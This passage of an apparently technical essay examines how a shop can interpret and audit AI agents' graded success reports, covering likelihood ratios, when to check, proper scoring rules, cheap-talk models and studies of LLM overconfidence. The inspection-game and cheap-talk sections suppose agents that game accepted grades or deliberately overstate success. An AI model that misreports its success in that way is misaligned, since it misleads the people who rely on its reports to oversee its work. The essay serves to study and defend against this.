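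That slow rate is a worst case for numerical confidence, where almost every report can have its own value. With 400 outcomes, their formula allows isotonic regression to produce up to 48 different success rates, each based on about eight reports. A scale of four grades produces at most four, and the error in each falls as one over the square root of the number of reports with that grade. Isotonic regression still has an advantage for numerical confidence, because it chooses the groups itself and so removes the arbitrary choice that affects ECE. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses these groups to draw calibration charts.

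### The likelihood ratio of a grade

The 70% for "very likely" depends on the mix of refunds as well as on the agent. In the history, 225 of the 400 refunds succeeded, a base rate of 56%. Suppose the shop starts using the agent for a slower payment method, where only 25% of refunds arrive in time. To interpret the same grade there, the shop needs a quantity that measures the grade's evidence separately from the base rate.

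Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of success and failure after a grade:

P(success | grade) = P(success) × P(grade | success) / P(grade)

P(failure | grade) = P(failure) × P(grade | failure) / P(grade)

Dividing the success line by the failure line removes P(grade) and leaves

odds after the grade = odds before × P(grade | success) / P(grade | failure).

The fraction at the end is the grade's likelihood ratio. Doctors use the same ratio for test results, and Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009), in *Likelihood ratios*, recommend a separate one for each level of a graded result, because a single cutoff between "positive" and "negative" loses information. In one of their examples, an eye scan result has a ratio of 20, which they class as large, but it raises a patient's chance of glaucoma from 2.5% to only a little more than a third.

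The agent gave "very likely" to 140 of the 225 refunds that succeeded (62%) and to 60 of the 175 that failed (34%). The ratio of these two rates is 0.622 / 0.343, or 1.81. The odds of success before the grade were 225 to 175, or 1.29. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives 2.33, which is a probability of 70%, the same as the share of "very likely" refunds that succeeded (140 of 200). At a base rate of 25%, the odds before the grade are 1 to 3, or 0.33. Multiplying by 1.81 gives odds of 0.60, and the probability of success is 0.60 / 1.60, or about 38%.

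| Grade | Share of successes | Share of failures | Ratio | Success at 56% base rate | Success at 25% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 62% | 34% | 1.81 | 70% | 38% |
| Likely | 24% | 26% | 0.95 | 55% | 24% |
| Doubtful | 11% | 21% | 0.52 | 40% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 3% | 19% | 0.14 | 15% | 4% |

So with the slower payment method, a refund graded "very likely" will probably fail. The ratios are also estimates. A 95% interval for the 1.81 runs from about 1.4 to 2.3, which puts the 38% chance of success between 32% and 43%. The 0.14 for "unlikely" is based on six successes and could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.32.

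If an agent gives a grade to the same share of its successes as of its failures, the ratio is 1 and the grade doesn't change the verifier's odds that the action succeeded. This agent's "likely" has a ratio close to 1, so although the word sounds encouraging, a shop that receives it learns almost nothing.

Some real agents come close to this in every report. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents on computer-aided design tasks, with checks on the work in two conditions. In both, qwen3.7-max kept stating a confidence of 1.0 whether or not it had succeeded, and its AUROC was 0.50 in one and 0.55 in the other. The checks did improve its claims of completion. Recalibration can't make such a grade informative, because it would only replace "1.0" with the base rate.

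*Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) fits isotonic regression to agents' stated confidence, separately for each model and domain, because the relation between confidence and correctness varied between datasets. Calibrated confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. With run-time checks added, harmful actions fell to 10–13% of the original number.

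### When the ratio does not carry over

The 38% figure depends on the ratio being the same for both payment methods, which it is if the agent still gives "very likely" to 62% of its successes and 34% of its failures. The ratio can differ if the mix of easy and hard cases changes, or if the agent already takes the base rate into account when it chooses a grade.

Medical tests have the first problem. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that most errors occur in patients close to the line between healthy and ill, so a test's accuracy depends on how many such patients there are. In the paper's hypothetical example, a test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of healthy people in a study of clear-cut cases, but the figures fall to 72% and 92% in a study of the general population. If 10% of patients are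 infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first set of figures and 50% by the second.

"Paid by the promised date" is a cutoff of the same kind. A refund due within hours of the deadline is harder to grade than one that arrives ten days early. If most refunds by the slower method arrive close to the deadline, the agent will probably grade more of its failures "very likely". If the share of failures with that grade rose from 34% to 50%, the ratio would drop to 1.24 and the chance of success to 29%.

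An agent that knows the slower method usually fails might save "very likely" for the few refunds that have a 70% chance of succeeding. The grade would then still mean 70%, and a shop that adjusted it to 38% would be correcting for the base rate twice. To find out whether to adjust, the shop can check 20 new refunds graded "very likely". It should expect 14 successes if the grade's success rate has stayed the same, and seven or eight if the ratio has stayed the same instead.

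Ratios also let the shop avoid the 25 nearly empty groups that five belief words and five evidence levels would create. Parikh and colleagues multiply the ratios of several tests, so the shop could estimate five ratios for belief and five for evidence, then multiply the two that apply to a given refund. This is valid only if, among refunds with the same outcome, knowing one grade doesn't help predict the other. An agent that copies its evidence grade into the belief field would badly violate this condition. With a ratio of 1.81 for each grade, the shop would count the same information twice and calculate a probability of 81% when the correct probability was still 70%.

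### When to check a report

Let p be the probability that the action succeeded, given the grade. A check costs the shop k and detects any failure, which the shop can then fix at no further cost. An undetected failure costs L.

If the shop accepts the report, it loses L with probability 1 − p, an average of (1 − p)L. If it checks, it pays k for certain. It should therefore check when

(1 − p)L > k, or equally, when 1 − p > k/L.

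Weather forecasters derive the same rule for deciding when to protect against bad weather. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* cites a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a crew should go out once the chance of ice exceeds 12.5%, even if ice is less likely than not.

Suppose a check costs the shop $5.

| Grade | Chance of failure | Average loss if L = $10 | Check? | Average loss if L = $15 | Check? |
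|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 30% | $3.00 | No | $4.50 | No |
| Likely | 45% | $4.50 | No | $6.75 | Yes |
| Doubtful | 60% | $6.00 | Yes | $9.00 | Yes |
| Unlikely | 85% | $8.50 | Yes | $12.75 | Yes |

These figures are for the old base rate. With the slower payment method, an action graded "very likely" has a 62% chance of having failed if the ratio holds, and the shop should check it even when L is only $10.

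At L = $10, following the rule over the 400 reports costs $1,550, compared with $1,750 for never checking and $2,000 for always checking, so the grades save $200. Perfect grades would let the shop check only the 175 failures, for $875. At L = $15, the saving over always checking is $100. The shop should check every report when L is above about $17 and none when L is below about $6, so outside that range the grades make no difference. Richardson shows that a forecast has the most value, relative to a perfect one, when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate of the event. For this shop, that means an L of about $11.

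Real checks miss some failures. If a check finds only a share d of them and raises no false alarms, the shop should use it when d(1 − p)L > k. For "likely" at L = $15, a check that finds 70% of failures prevents an average loss of $4.73, which no longer covers its $5 price. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes a related case where an agent can act on a stored belief, abstain, or pay for an imperfect check first. If a mistake would be expensive enough, the agent should not act even after a reassuring result, so it should abstain without paying for the check.

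### Why some top grades need a check anyway

Under the rule, the shop should accept every "very likely" report at either value of L. If it does, it will never learn that the 70% has gone out of date, because a new version of the model could double the number of unnoticed failures without changing the shop's counts.

A random sample solves this fairly cheaply. At L = $10, checking a "very likely" refund costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $3, so checking 20 out of 200 costs the shop a net $40. If the true rate is still 70%, only about 0.5% of such samples would have fewer than nine successes. Twenty checks won't reveal a drop from 70% to 60%, though. The sample has to be random because some refunds, such as those customers complain about, are unusually likely to have failed.

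Random checks also matter if the agent can learn which grades the shop accepts, since it could then write "very likely" every time. Game theorists call this the inspection game, in which neither always inspecting nor never inspecting is stable. In the version that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) analyzes, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of inspection exceeds the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. If the penalty were 20 times the gain, the shop would have to check a little over 5% of reports.

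*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the inspected party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. A shop with a monthly budget for checks would therefore benefit from keeping some in reserve until the end of the month. This deterrence requires a penalty that changes the agent's behavior, such as a lower reward in training. If the agent no longer learns, random checks are useful only for measurement.

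### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Instead of correcting an agent's grades afterwards, the shop could score them so that the agent does best by reporting what it believes. Suppose the agent believes that the refund will succeed with probability q, and states s. Its Brier score is (1 − s)² if the refund succeeds and s² if it fails. The score it should expect is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = q − 2qs + s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

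The stated confidence s affects the expected score only through the term (s − q)², which is smallest, at zero, when s equals the agent's belief q. Since lower scores are better, the agent does best by stating q. If it believes there is a 70% chance that its action succeeded, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 90% gives 0.25.

Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only the honest forecast gives the best expected result. Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. Suppose the shop penalized the agent by the distance between its stated confidence s and the outcome, which is 1 − s after a success and s after a failure. An agent that believed it had a 70% chance of having succeeded would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it reported 70% and 0.30 if it reported 100%, so the score would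 reward exaggeration.

The leftover term, q(1 − q), is largest when q is 50% and zero when the agent knows the answer, so an agent improves its expected score by reading the record back before it reports. Developers also use the Brier score as a training reward. But the proof concerns only what the agent believes. An agent that believes 95% when the real rate is 60% will report 95% and score badly, and it can improve only by changing its beliefs.

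### Scoring grades instead of numbers

The Brier score is calculated from probabilities, so the shop first has to publish one for each grade, for example the 70%, 55%, 40% and 15% from its history. The agent then minimizes its expected score by choosing the grade whose probability is closest to its belief. The published probabilities therefore define the grades, with boundaries halfway between them. "Very likely" means a belief above 62.5%, "likely" means 47.5% to 62.5%, "doubtful" means 27.5% to 47.5%, and "unlikely" means below 27.5%.

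An agent that is 95% sure is still scored as if it had said 70%, which raises its expected penalty by 0.0625. If that happens often, the scale needs another grade at the top. The shop should also keep the numbers fixed for a stated period. If it updates them after every refund, the boundaries between grades also move, and the same word from the same agent will mean different things in different weeks.

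For outcomes that have a natural order, the ranked probability score adds up Brier scores differently. Suppose the refund can end up unpaid, paid late or paid on time, and the agent gives a probability for each. The score is the sum of the Brier scores for two yes-or-no questions, one at each boundary between outcomes: whether the refund is unpaid, and whether it is either unpaid or paid late.

| | Unpaid | Paid late | Paid on time | Ranked probability score if unpaid |
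|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10% | 70% | 20% | (0.1 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.85 |
| Agent B | 10% | 20% | 70% | (0.1 − 1)² + (0.3 − 1)² = 1.30 |

Both agents gave the true outcome 10%. A Brier score that ignored the order and added up the squared errors for the three outcomes would give each of them 1.34. The ranked score penalizes A's forecast less because "late" is closer to "unpaid" than "on time" is. The ranked score remains proper because each question has its own Brier score, and the honest answer minimizes all of them. The software package scoringrules documents an extension that applies the Brier score at every possible threshold of a continuous outcome, such as the number of days until the money arrives.

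The ranked score needs probabilities, too. It doesn't give a bare "very likely" any meaning that the shop hasn't already published.

### What an agent that wants to overstate can convey

Now suppose nobody scores the agent, and it wants the shop to think slightly better of each refund than the facts justify. Economists call its report cheap talk, because the agent can send any report without penalty and the shop can't verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium such a sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The theorem still holds, though Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected parts of its proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

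In the standard example, the agent knows a number x, here the refund's real chance of success, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shop reads the agent's report and estimates x. The shop wants its estimate to be as close as possible to x, while the agent wants it to be as close as possible to x + b, where the bias b is 0.05. Both measure closeness by squared distance.

Exact reports can't be credible, because if the shop believed them, an agent that knew the probability was 0.60 would write 0.65. When the agent reports an interval instead, the shop uses the midpoint as its estimate. The agent can then overstate only by reporting the next interval up, which may raise the estimate further than it wants. For the agent to report honestly on both sides of a boundary t, it must have no preference between the two neighboring midpoints when x = t, so its preferred estimate,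 t + b, must lie exactly halfway between them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) derives from this condition that each interval is 4b wider than the one below it.

With b = 0.05, each interval is 0.20 wider than the last. If there are three and the lowest has width w, then

w + (w + 0.20) + (w + 0.40) = 1, so w = 0.133.

The boundaries fall at 0.133 and 0.467, so the top interval covers more than half the scale. At the upper boundary, the agent would like an estimate of 0.517, halfway between the midpoints 0.300 and 0.733, as required. Four intervals would need 4w + 1.20 = 1, which makes w negative, so this agent can credibly convey at most three grades, even if a shop offers it ten.

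A larger bias allows fewer intervals. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) shows that at most N intervals are possible once the bias reaches 1/(2N(N + 1)), so a bias between 1/24 and 1/12 allows three. At a bias of 1/4 or more, only one interval remains and the reports carry no information. Even with a small bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the shop ignores the reports and the agent has no reason to make them informative.

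The three-level limit applies to belief grades. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie about it. If the shop can find the read-back in the trajectory, an evidence grade is closer to verifiable disclosure, so the agent's wish to look good doesn't limit the grade to three levels.

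Sobel and Crawford also assume that the sender works out which report serves it best, which an AI agent may not do. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the sender's role and told each one the true number, its bias and the payoffs. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias rather than an interval, whether the instructions stressed honesty or payoff. A recipient with a record of past messages could subtract the excess.

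Some of the models could have played the equilibrium. When the researchers told them how many intervals it had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. But vagueness wouldn't have helped the models in this experiment, because the simulated recipient learned to correct for each model's bias. We therefore don't know what they would do where vagueness does help. They also received the number in the prompt and had no action of their own to defend.

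## Experiments on the scale itself

Anyone designing success reports must choose how many levels the scale has and whether they are numbers or words. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) varied only the scale in the prompt. They tested six main models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two LLaMA 4 models and two Qwen3 models. They also used a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for a robustness check in one part of the study. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number. The prompt defined the bottom of the scale as "no confidence at all" and the top as "absolute certainty", but did not define the levels in between. None of the tasks involved tool use.

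### Clustering on round numbers

On the usual 0–100 scale, each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42.1% of cases and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all questions, so a rating of 100 was almost no help in judging whether an answer was right.

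In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) likewise found that Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one question set.

Dai and Wang suspect that models favor round numbers because these are common in training text. When about to state their confidence, two of the models put over 92% of the next-token probability on multiples of five. But a model that usually writes 95 will show this pattern whatever the cause, so the measurement doesn't establish why models favor round numbers.

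### What meta-d′ measures

To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychology. A model that is better at a task usually gets a higher AUROC, even if its confidence reports make no better use of the information available to it, and meta-d′ is meant to correct for this. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) explains the standard version, which requires a task with two possible answers. For example, an agent might look at refund records and decide whether each customer has received the money.

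1. Measure the decisions. The agent answers "paid" for 84% of the refunds that arrived and for 16% of those that didn't. On a normal curve, these shares correspond to z-scores of about +1 and −1. The difference between them is d′, here 2.0.
2. Work out what ideal confidence would look like. In the underlying model, each record gives the agent some evidence, which varies around +1 for paid refunds and −1 for unpaid ones. The agent answers "paid" when the evidence is above zero, and an ideal observer is more confident the further it is from zero. If this observer reports high confidence whenever the distance exceeds 1, it does so for 59% of its correct decisions and 14% of its wrong ones.
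3. Look at the agent's actual confidence. Say it reports high confidence for 61% of its correct decisions and 28% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce this pattern if its d′ were only 1.4, and that figure is the agent's meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′. The ratio is 0.7, which means that some of the information behind the agent's decisions didn't reach its confidence.

The ratio can be at most 1 when an agent's confidence rests on the same evidence as its decision. It could exceed 1 if the agent reads the record back after deciding but before giving its rating, because the rating then draws on new evidence.

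### Scales from 0–5 to 0–100

| Scale | Average meta-d′, seven models | Average ratio | Ratio, GPT-5.2 | Ratio, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

For all seven models, the 0–20 scale had the highest ratio and the 0–5 scale had the lowest meta-d′. The share of correct answers barely changed between scales. The 0–20 scale also kept its advantage over 0–100 when Dai and Wang changed the prompt or sampled answers more randomly, though they tried these changes on only one or two models.

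The next experiment kept the top of the scale at 100 and raised the bottom. A scale of 20–100 made little difference. On a scale of 60–100, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The models did not spread their ratings over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1% of it, or a little over one point.

Unusual ranges weakened the preference for round numbers but didn't remove it. GPT-5.2 chose multiples of five for 94% of its ratings on a 0–100 scale and for 72% to 77% on scales of 0–73, 7–79 and 14–86, and its ratio dropped to about 0.85. On a scale of 3–38, between 9% and 21% of each model's ratings fell clearly outside the range. Even replacing 0–100 with 0–97 lowered the ratio by 0.02 for all six models.

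### Problems with the comparison

The ranking of scales is less certain than it appears in the table, partly because of how Dai and Wang defined high confidence. They rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1 and counted it as high if it exceeded 0.9, or 0.95 in an alternative analysis. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high, since a 4 becomes 0.8, while on 0–20 both 19 and 20 exceed the lower cut-off. Changing the number of levels therefore also changes what counts as high. Raising the lower bound of the scale has the same effect. A model that keeps writing 95 exceeds the 0.9 cut-off on 0–100 but not on 60–100, where 95 becomes 0.875.

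Dai and Wang's printed formulas also depart from the standard method, which takes d′ from the agent's decisions and meta-d′ from its confidence, as in the refund example. Their formulas calculate both from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cut-off. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, warns against this on open-ended questions, where there is no two-way decision to supply d′. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is then close to 1 by construction, and differences between models don't show how well their confidence works. Cacioli had used the ratio this way in an earlier version of the paper and dropped it. The warning seems to apply here. Dividing LLaMA-4-Maverick's meta-d′ by its ratio gives a d′ of about 1.8 on the 0–5 scale and 2.0 on the 0–100 scale, although the model answered 76% of questions correctly on both.

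Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Of 1,000 typical answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 0–100 scale, 780 are right and 220 are wrong. The model rates 684 of them at 100, 540 right and 144 wrong. No right answer can rank above those 144 wrong ones, because 100 is the top of the scale. Even if the model ordered all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed 0.57, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. Using their separate figures for each question set raises the limit to 0.64 at most.

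The 0–20 scale also had a lower ECE than 0–5 for all six main models, and ECE doesn't depend on the cut-offs. But a shop can correct poor calibration from its own counts, so a lower ECE is a weaker reason to prefer a scale. The clustering is well supported, but the advantage of 0–20 needs to be confirmed by a repeat experiment that reports AUROC for every scale.

Cacioli's replacement for the ratio would suit such a repeat, and it works on grades without numbers. It is the share of the uncertainty about success that the grade removes:

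1 − H(success | grade) / H(success),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For the shop's 400 invented reports, this is 1 − 0.895/0.989, or about 9%.

### Are five levels too few?

The result may not count against a five-level success report whose levels are defined by evidence, although it appears to. Such definitions give the agent a test for each level. The 0–5 scale, which has six levels, gave a model no way to tell a 2 from a 3 except that 3 is higher.

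The better performance of the 0–20 scale may also not require 21 levels. On the knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ratings on that scale were about as spread out as if it had used seven levels equally often, compared with three on the 0–100 scale. An ordinary worded scale could have seven levels.

Servajean and Servajean used a five-level scale with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. With at least 10,000 trials for each model and task, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Five levels can therefore preserve most of the available information, though Mistral used essentially only two levels on one task.

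Studies of models that grade other texts give mixed evidence. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six models and twelve people score the same 150 items. The models agreed with the people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, but raters could use fractions, so the study didn't test the effect of having few levels. In *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators* (2024), most models repeated their own scores less consistently on a five-point Likert scale (a scale of ordered response categories) than on numerical scales. Neither study asked models about their own success.

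An experiment on agents could settle the matter by holding the runs fixed. Researchers would take finished runs in which the agent claims success and check the real outcomes in the environment. The model would then grade every run, in separate sessions, on four scales:

- 0–4 with only the ends labeled;
- five belief words, from "very unlikely" to "very likely";
- five levels defined by evidence;
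- 0–20 with only the ends labeled.

The bare 0–4 scale and the evidence scale both have five levels, so a difference in AUROC between them would come from the definitions. A difference between the 0–4 and 0–20 scales would come from the number of levels. If the evidence scale did as well as 0–20, five clearly defined levels would be enough. If it did no better than 0–4, defining the levels would not have helped. Detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUROC would take very roughly 370 successes and 370 failures, assuming AUROCs near 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two estimates.

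A program could also assign the evidence level from the trajectory, to test whether the agent's own grade adds information. A follow-up should show agents the scale before they start, because an agent that knows a higher grade requires a read-back may perform one and catch its own mistakes.

### Words against numbers

Replacing numbers with words has improved calibration in some tests, but it hasn't reliably helped models separate right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran compared a scale of ten labeled levels with a 0–100 scale on four models and two question sets. The AUROC for correctness was between 0.53 and 0.65 with labels and between 0.51 and 0.68 with numbers, so both formats were often little better than guessing.

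Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked two older models how sure they were of each word in a translation. The worded scale had six levels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

| Model | ECE, numbers | ECE, words | Error detection (F1), numbers | Error detection (F1), words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya23 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

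Reporting confidence in words cut the calibration error by more than half for both models but made Aya23 worse at finding mistakes. Marashian and colleagues assigned the words numbers in equal steps from 0 to 1, and the improvement in calibration depends partly on those numbers.

Kumaran's main finding is that a model's confidence rating predicted whether it would show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know" better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Each model made this decision in a separate step, after giving its answer and rating. The difference averaged 0.16 in AUROC, with no significant difference between ratings in words and in numbers, and the pattern also held in models that reason at length before answering. If it carries over to agents, "very likely" would partly reflect how ready the agent is to stand by its claim. An agent that has just ended its run has already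 decided that the work is finished, which might push its ratings toward the top of the scale. Nobody has tested this on acting agents in Kumaran's setup.

Changing a question's wording can also change stated confidence, even when the meaning stays the same. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) altered prompts with typos, synonyms and added trigger words, and lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They tried only to lower confidence, whereas someone who wanted a shop to accept a false claim would need to raise it. Evidence grades are less vulnerable, since rewording a prompt can't change whether a read-back appears in the trajectory.

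### Asking about effort and ability

The question put to the model may matter more than the format of the answer. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort they had spent and how able they were to do the task. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, and high effort indicated a likely failure. The best single rating beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. This overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results.

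Effort ratings worked best on tasks that needed reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings worked best on tasks that needed factual recall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the ratings stayed largely the same when words replaced the numbers on the scale.

The same paper also tested whether these questions help a model decide when not to answer. On hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right 28% of the time when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 35% if it first considered its confidence and to 39% if it first considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved under any of these conditions.

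A shop could easily add an effort question to its success reports, but it would have to check the answers against its own refunds. High effort may mean something different for an agent, since a careful agent also spends effort checking its work.

### How people read probability words

When the verifier is a person, they must also understand a worded grade as it was intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes definitions of its probability words, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports were meant to convey. Readers gave estimates closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and they differed widely from one another.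 Their views on climate change partly explained the differences. US Army officers had disagreed similarly about the Admiralty code's ratings.

Printing the numerical range beside each word brought readers' estimates closer to the official meanings. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, which covered 24 countries and 17 languages. The ranges also helped readers tell the terms apart.

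In success reports, the number printed beside a phrase like "very likely" has to come from the agent's track record. The shop's hypothetical agent was right only 70% of the time when it wrote "very likely", so printing "90–100%" beside those words would make its overconfidence more convincing. "Very likely (140 of 200 such refunds arrived on time)" gives the reader the measured rate and the number of cases it is based on.

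## Experiments in which agents forecast their own success

Coding agents have a poor track record of estimating their own success. Kaddour and colleagues compared agents' estimates with test results on 100 coding tasks, and Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did the same on more than 1,600. Both studies asked for percentages. Their AUROC results should be a fair guide to graded reports too, but they don't show how well a model would use a worded scale.

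### Before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The changes average 107 lines across four files. Each of three models wrote a patch (a set of code changes) for every task. Separate instances of the same model then estimated the patch's chance of success, but they couldn't run any code to test it.

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates before and after the work. They also showed an instance the finished patch and told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

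| Model (patches that passed) | Estimate | Mean | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
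| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Every average forecast is far too high. Using each model's pass rate as the forecast for every task would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, better than any forecast in the table. A shop wouldn't know the pass rate in advance, but it could estimate it from earlier tasks.

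The agents were also overconfident about failed patches more often than they were underconfident about successful ones. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful patches were below 30%. In the ordinary review after the work, 72% of failed patches received estimates of 70% or higher, and would have been graded "likely" if that grade had meant 70% or more.

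For all three models, the estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, even though the later forecaster also had the patch. The differences could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after.

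Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early forecaster put the chance of success at 45%, because it thought the agent might not find the exact name the browser's engine used for the setting. The later forecaster saw tidy code, judged that its logic "seems sound", and gave 82%, but the patch failed. This case illustrates the explanation but can't confirm it. The safer conclusion from 100 tasks is that seeing the finished code didn't noticeably help. That is discouraging for success reports, because an agent can only make them after the work is finished.

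### Confidence while the agent works

These are the average estimates that Kaddour and colleagues collected during the runs, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Share of steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |

Confidence fell as the work went on, but not mainly in runs that were going wrong. Claude's estimates dropped by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 in runs that failed, so stopping runs after a sharp drop would have ended more of the successful ones. Kaddour and colleagues call this doubt uninformative. That seems a little strong for Gemini, whose AUROC rose to 0.64, but Gemini had only 22 successes, so the figure is very uncertain.

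Claude's average confidence was 17% three-quarters of the way through and 61% for the finished patch. Part of the reason may be that the work was visibly incomplete at the earlier checkpoint. A confidence threshold that suits one checkpoint would be useless at the other.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend when they asked the agent doing the task. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in a software project. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each call, it estimated its chance of resolving the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the tasks.

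All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, substantially reduced its overconfidence. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. Then their confidence gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below its starting point. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they reviewed the work after submitting it. Users of such a model should therefore probably ask for its confidence in a separate question after the run, and ignore any confidence it reported near the end of the work.

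This final AUROC was significantly higher than the AUROC after the first tool call for only four of the ten models. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

Confidence may have risen in one study and fallen in the other because the forecaster was the acting agent in one and an onlooker in the other, but the models, the tasks and the wording of the question also differed. Asking the agent and an onlooker the same question during the same runs would isolate the effect of the forecaster's role. Training may also change the pattern. For example, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the eventual outcome of a run as the training target for the confidence an agent states at each step.

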